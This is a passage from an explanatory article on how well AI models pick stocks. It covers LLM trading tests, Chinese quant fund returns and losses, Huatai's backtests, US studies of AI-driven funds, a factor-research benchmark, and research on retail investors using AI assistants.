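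It isn't clear how much better the new models would do. Yu and colleagues compared their 21 models' stock returns with their scores on LMArena, a site that ranks LLMs by users' votes, and found a rank correlation of only 0.05. The Hong Kong researchers also found that the models that did best in their earlier reasoning tests weren't always the best traders. But luck affects returns over a few weeks so much that a real advantage for better models could easily go unnoticed.

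Forecasts of company earnings offer a clearer way to measure progress, because many separate forecasts can be checked each quarter. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts of calls with investors and up to ten web searches. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time, the best result so far, according to the Bloomberg article. The article gives no comparison with a simple rule, such as always predicting a rise. Doug Clinton, who runs the firm, says the models tend to improve with each release, but he isn't a neutral judge, because he also manages a fund driven by LLMs. Even a correct earnings forecast makes money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it.

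## Funds and investors that already use AI

In finance, "AI" can mean LLMs, but it also includes models trained on market data, similar to KTD-Fin's eighteen trained factor models. Quantitative funds, or quants, have used models of this kind for years.

The Chinese entrepreneur Liang Wenfeng is involved with both kinds of AI. He founded DeepSeek, which makes one of the LLMs in KTD-Fin, and co-owns High-Flyer, a quantitative fund firm. High-Flyer returned 56.6% in 2025, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek founder's High-Flyer ranks among China's top hedge-fund firms*. News reports that AI funds have beaten human managers are usually about firms like High-Flyer, so they are poor evidence of how well a chatbot can pick stocks.

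### China's quantitative funds

In 2025, long-only quantitative funds, which buy shares but don't sell short, returned 44.7%, more than 20 percentage points ahead of funds run by human stock pickers. These figures come from the brokerage Citic Securities, as reported in Hedgeweek's *AI-powered quant funds attract billions as Chinese investors shift from stock pickers*. A Chinese report, 中财网's *AI量化基金吸金狂潮* (2026), gives the lead as 20.3 points.

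The firm Ubiquant raised 2.6 billion yuan for a new fund in less than two hours. By mid-2026, quantitative funds managed more than 2.6 trillion yuan, over twice as much as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *China's Quantum Funds Surge in Popularity as AI Outperforms Human Traders* (2026) puts the total in China's hedge funds at 8 trillion yuan, so quantitative funds managed about a third of it.

But 2025 was an unusually good year. In the first half of 2024, quantitative funds lost more than other Chinese stock hedge funds, according to China Securities figures in The Express Tribune. They also lost heavily in July 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *China's quant hedge funds rebound after July rout*.

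| Period | Quantitative funds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | −8.6% | −3% (equity hedge funds) |
| 2025 | +44.7% | about +24% (human stock pickers) |
| July 2026 | about −17% | −8% (CSI 300), −20% (CSI 1000) |

Chinese quant funds also did badly in October 2026. Those linked to the CSI 300 lost 11% that month, which left them down 8.5% for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026). All six long-only strategies it covers trailed their indexes in October, although some were still well ahead for the year. Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October AI selloff* reports that some human managers also had double-digit losses that month.

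### Style, survivorship and fees

Many Chinese quants favour small and mid-sized companies, so their results depend a lot on how those companies do. In July 2026, the quants lost about twice as much as the CSI 300 but somewhat less than the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies. Whether that was a bad result depends on which index they are compared with. Part of their 20-point lead in 2025 could also have come from the type of company they held.

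Index-enhanced funds give a better idea of skill. Each holds a portfolio similar to a particular index and uses models to try to beat it, so its returns can be compared with that index. In the first half of 2025, these funds beat their indexes by an average of 14.17 percentage points. A year later, the average lead across 1,236 funds was only 3.11 points, according to Huxiu's *幻方一个月跌22%，中国量化从"印钞机"到集体回撤，问题出在哪* (2026).

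Even a fund's lead over the right index can come from its investment style, such as leaning toward small, cheap or fast-growing companies. Li Ziang, who heads AI investing at the Chinese fund company Hongde, explained this in a talk in November 2026. For some years, a fund's lead may also have included profits from newly listed shares. As more money goes into the same style, stock picking gets harder, but the style itself can do better for a while because the new money pushes up prices. A fund can therefore report rising profits while it gains less and less from its skill at choosing companies.

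In July 2026, investors moved from very small companies to large, established ones, and many funds sold the same shares at once, according to 中财网's *量化基金两周自由落体暴跌* (2026). In one week, 73 quantitative products tracking the CSI 1000 lost 14% on average, while the index lost a little over 12%. About 2 percentage points of the funds' loss came from their own choices, and the rest came from the fall in the index.

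Li Ziang also warned that even when a fund limits its style exposures, its measured alpha can fall when a style does badly, because its models may work well only among certain kinds of stock. Removing the average effect of a style doesn't remove this dependence, so the warning also applies to KTD-Fin's attribution.

Published averages also tend to leave out failures. Suppose eight of ten funds gain 20% and the other two lose 30% and close. The average gain is 10% for all ten funds but 20% for the survivors. This survivorship bias is probably strongest in rankings of large firms, since firms often become large by doing well. Huxiu reported that in the first half of 2026, index-enhanced funds from managers with more than 5 billion yuan beat their indexes by 6.54 points, compared with 0.14 points for managers with less than 1 billion. Large firms may have better models, but part of the gap could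 be due to firms that grew because lucky returns attracted money.

Fees can consume most of a fund's lead over its index. Suppose a hypothetical fund gains 15% in a year when its index gains 10%. If it charges 1.5% of assets and then a fifth of the remaining profit, the investor keeps 10.8%, which is only 0.8 points more than the index. Hedgeweek doesn't specify whether the 44.7% for 2025 is before or after fees.

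### Huatai's AI models

The brokerage Huatai Securities regularly publishes results for its own AI models, so readers can track how they perform after their backtests. Its main stock-picking model scores every stock by combining two deep-learning systems. One uses 27 measures drawn from high-frequency trading data, and the other learns directly from lower-frequency prices and volumes.

From the start of 2026 to 26 June, the group of stocks with the highest scores trailed an equal investment in every A-share by 0.25%, according to Huatai's *AI量价因子年内超额转负* (2026). In a backtest going back to the start of 2017, the same group had led by 27.84% a year.

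A portfolio built on these scores did much worse. It aims to beat the CSI 1000 but trailed it by 11.45%, after leading it by an average of 19.23% a year in the backtest. That lead typically varied by 6.32% a year. Based on these figures, the portfolio should have been about 9 points ahead after half a year, give or take 4 or 5. It did about 20 points worse than that, which is far too large a miss to be ordinary bad luck. Either the market had changed in a way the model couldn't handle, or the backtest made the model look better than it was. Huatai published the method in December 2023, so its designers knew how most of the earlier years had turned out.

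The portfolio also had tight risk limits. At least 80% of it had to be in companies from the index, and its Barra style exposures had to stay below 0.3, so a large style bet is unlikely to explain the loss. Heavy trading is also an unlikely explanation, because turnover was limited to about 15 times the portfolio's value a year, roughly the same as GPT-5.5's in KTD-Fin.

Huatai also runs a strategy that uses an LLM, though not to pick stocks directly. The LLM reads analysts' reports and writes comments on points such as unstated risks, what might move the share price and what the analyst only hints at. A smaller language model turns the reports and comments into numbers, which a conventional machine-learning model uses to rank stocks. This strategy trailed the CSI 500, an index of mid-sized companies, by 8.2% in the first half of 2026, compared with an average lead of 23.63% a year in its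 backtest.

The backtest is somewhat suspect because it starts in 2017 and Huatai introduced the method only in June 2025, so the LLM's training data may have included information about how some of the companies did. The results for 2026 don't have this problem. Still, the LLM's comments seem to have been useful. Since October 2024, the strategy has generally done better than an older version that used only the original reports.

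Half a year is a short time, and not all of Huatai's models failed. One that chooses between industries was 5.45 points ahead for the year, before trading costs. Still, Huatai, a large brokerage with good data and years of experience, had a poor half-year with both trained models and an LLM, so one bad half-year for KTD-Fin's agents would not have shown that they were worse than professional systems.

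### Human managers in China

Citic's figures imply that human stock pickers at Chinese hedge funds gained about 24% in 2025, so the average human manager also beat the CSI 300, which gained about 18%. Among 57 large private fund firms, some of them quantitative, more than 80% beat the Shanghai Composite index, which gained 18.41%, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2025, over 80% of the private equity funds* (2026).

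Active investors as a group can't beat the market, but professionals can if amateurs do badly enough. According to Huxiu, individual investors hold 30% to 39% of the A-share market by value but account for 60% to 70% of daily trading. Huxiu argues that quants made most of their money from these investors' pricing mistakes, and that too much money is now invested in the same opportunities. This is a plausible reason why professionals did so well in China and why their lead might not last.

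The managers' results have the same weaknesses as the quants'. The 57 firms were all large, and neither index is a fair comparison for a fund that holds small companies. In the year to early December 2026, Chinese hedge fund firms managing more than 10 billion yuan lost about 1% on average while their benchmark fell 10%, according to 中财网's *全球波动加剧 海外资金涌入中国量化对冲基金* (2026). The strongest strategies included trend following and market-neutral investing, which uses short positions to cancel out the market's movements. Funds using either strategy can lose less than a falling index without choosing good companies.

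### Funds that use AI in the United States

The longest record comes from American hedge funds. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) examined 7,896 of them from 2005 to 2024. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned using AI techniques to predict prices and generate trading signals.

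Before 2017, the AI-driven funds beat the others by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or roughly 6 points a year. Since then, their lead has been statistically indistinguishable from zero, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary of the research. Funds that adopted AI early lost their advantage too. One would expect this if a useful method spread and competition removed the profit.

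To check whether the early lead came from better-run firms rather than from AI, Chen, Sialm and Xu compared AI-driven funds with other funds run by the same firm. The AI-driven funds did better by about 0.35 points a month. That is fairly good evidence that the strategies helped, although a firm may have given its AI funds its best staff.

This record is weaker evidence about stock picking. Most AI-driven hedge funds trade on broad economic trends using assets that are easy to buy and sell, so many of them don't choose between companies. The group is also small, with about $12 billion in 2024. Most of the record is from before ChatGPT, so it mainly concerns trained models. Unlike China's quants in July 2026, these funds didn't move together much. The average correlation between two AI-driven funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds.

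Mutual funds, which are open to ordinary investors, are more relevant to the question. Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren found that AI-powered mutual funds did not beat the market but did significantly better than similar human-managed funds, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do AI-powered mutual funds outperform the market?* (2021). This suggests that the human managers trailed the market, unlike the Chinese managers in 2025. Chen and Ren attribute the AI funds' advantage to lower trading costs, better stock picking and fewer of the errors people tend to make. The blogger wasn't sure that "AI-powered" is a well-defined category, a fair objection since funds have an interest in using the label.

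There is less evidence on professional investors who use LLMs. *Generative AI and Asset Management* estimates how much each hedge fund relies on generative AI and checks the estimates against a survey of fund managers. It finds that the funds' use of these tools makes share prices reflect information better but at first widens the gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors. If so, early users could profit for a time, but everyone else would find it harder to beat the market.

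### LLMs as researchers

Instead of choosing stocks itself, an LLM can write a program that ranks them, test the program on past data and improve it. The KTD-Fin agents had no way to do this.

*Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, 2026) tested how well four recent LLMs do this kind of work on Chinese shares. Each model received detailed market data and a brokerage's research report with an idea for predicting returns. It turned the idea into factors, or programs that score every stock every day. Over seven rounds, it tested its factors on data from 2022 and 2023, studied the results and proposed new factors. Each run took 1.6 to 7.9 hours.

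A fixed rule then selected the best factors, leaving out any that were too similar to one already chosen. Zhang and colleagues tested this selection on data from 2024 and 2025, which the models hadn't seen during their research. Before testing, they removed the effects of the market, 32 industries and ten Barra styles. This makes the test much stricter than KTD-Fin's attribution, which doesn't account for industries and includes only price-based styles.

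The score depends on how the better-ranked half of the stocks did compared with all the stocks. Zhang and colleagues divided that half's average yearly lead by the lead's volatility. A ratio below 2 scores zero, and a ratio of 6 or more scores 100. Over 485 trading days, a ratio of 2 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.8, so luck alone would rarely produce a ratio that high.

| Model | Score after the first round | Final score | Reports passed |
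|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.0 | 74.7 | 7 of 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 17.0 | 56.6 | 5 of 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.1 | 35.8 | 4 of 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.5 | 26.2 | 3 of 7 |

The four models started at similar levels, but only the two from OpenAI improved much with further research. All four models' factors looked about equally good on the 2022 and 2023 data. Their results differed only on the later data, because DeepSeek and Muse Spark had more often found patterns that had arisen by chance in the earlier years.

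One of the reports proposed looking for past price charts that resemble a stock's current one. GPT-6.1 Sol removed parts of the method one at a time, found that some made no difference, and moved on to a better idea based on price movements within the day. It scored 82.1. DeepSeek mostly adjusted the settings of its best version, and scored zero because none of its 123 factors qualified.

These results are the best evidence so far that LLMs can help to pick stocks. Using mainly price and trading data, the models found signals that still worked after market, industry and style effects were removed. The KTD-Fin agents had only prices and volumes, in much less detail, and showed no such skill. The models that found signals were newer, had better data and were able to test ideas, and each of these differences could explain part of the gap.

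But a high score doesn't guarantee a profit, because the scoring ignores trading costs. A strategy that beats the market by 4% a year with a volatility of 1% has an excellent ratio of 4, but trading costs of 5% a year would more than cancel that lead. Signals based on movements within the day often change quickly, so they require a lot of trading.

The models also had a lot of help. Their instructions contained detailed advice from experienced researchers on how to avoid being misled by past data, and the fixed rule chose better factors than the models did, averaging 48.4 when the models' own choices would have averaged 35.9. All the comparisons use factors that the models wrote, so they don't show whether a human researcher would have done better. The models may also have read about 2024 and 2025 in training, which could have helped them. But knowing which styles or industries did well wouldn't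 have helped much, because the scoring removes those effects.

### Private investors with an AI assistant

For most private investors, an AI assistant's advice on how to spread their money probably matters more than its ability to pick winning stocks. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied customers of a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She could link what investors asked to what the assistant answered and what they then bought and sold.

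Baldinger estimates that the assistant shifted 7.6 percentage points of new users' portfolios toward index funds and away from individual stocks. Because investors began using the assistant at different times, Baldinger could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in new users' portfolios with the change in other investors' portfolios over the same period. Suppose new users raise their share in index funds from 40% to 50%, while the others go from 40% to 42.4%. The estimated effect is 10 points minus 2.4, or 7.6.

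The shift reduced the investors' return loss by an average of 0.43 percentage points. Return loss is the expected return an investor gives up by taking risks that a better-spread portfolio would avoid. For example, an investor might keep half her money in cash earning 4% and half in five stocks with an expected return of 9% and a volatility of 30%. Her portfolio would have an expected return of 6.5% and a volatility of 15%. An index fund with the same 15% volatility and an expected return of 9% would raise her expected return by 2.5 points without adding risk.

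Her five stocks are riskier than an index fund, even though they are no worse than the average stock. Bad news at one company has a large effect on her portfolio, while in an index fund it is mostly offset by good news at others. An assistant can fix this without forecasting how the companies will do. It only has to point out that she owns too few stocks and give the standard advice to buy an index fund, which appears in many books and articles that LLMs have learned from.

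Return loss fell the most, by 1.01 points, for investors with the least diversified portfolios. The average improvement of 0.43 points is worth $430 a year on $100,000. That is an expected gain calculated from the portfolios, and actual returns will depend on the market. It is still easier to count on than a similar gain from stock picking, which would take decades to tell apart from luck.

The main weakness is that investors chose when to start using the assistant. Someone who has just decided to sort out her finances might ask an AI for advice and buy an index fund in the same week, but she might have bought the fund without the advice. Comparing changes over time removes lasting differences between investors, but not the effect of a decision like hers. Customers of a wealth-management platform may also be more willing than most people to act on advice.

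Chatbots recommended concentrated portfolios to Carlin and colleagues, and the results may differ because the questions did. Those researchers asked for portfolios that would beat the market, while Baldinger's investors asked about many things, including risk, retirement and taxes. The assistant could also take account of what the investors already owned. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) attributes their move into index funds to this personalisation. Gupta supervised Baldinger's doctoral research, so he isn't an independent judge of it.

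King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* compares nine LLMs with 190 professional advisers, all choosing from the same seven portfolios for ten fictional clients. Most of the LLMs recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did, but this hardly reduced long-term volatility and could cost an investor up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested.

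*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment on pension savings in which participants were randomly given one of two quite different LLM recommendations. They followed the advice substantially, but it mainly changed how much risk they took and did not reliably improve their returns relative to that risk. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than Baldinger's that people act on LLM advice. However, each participant received only one recommendation, while Baldinger's investors could keep asking questions about their own money.
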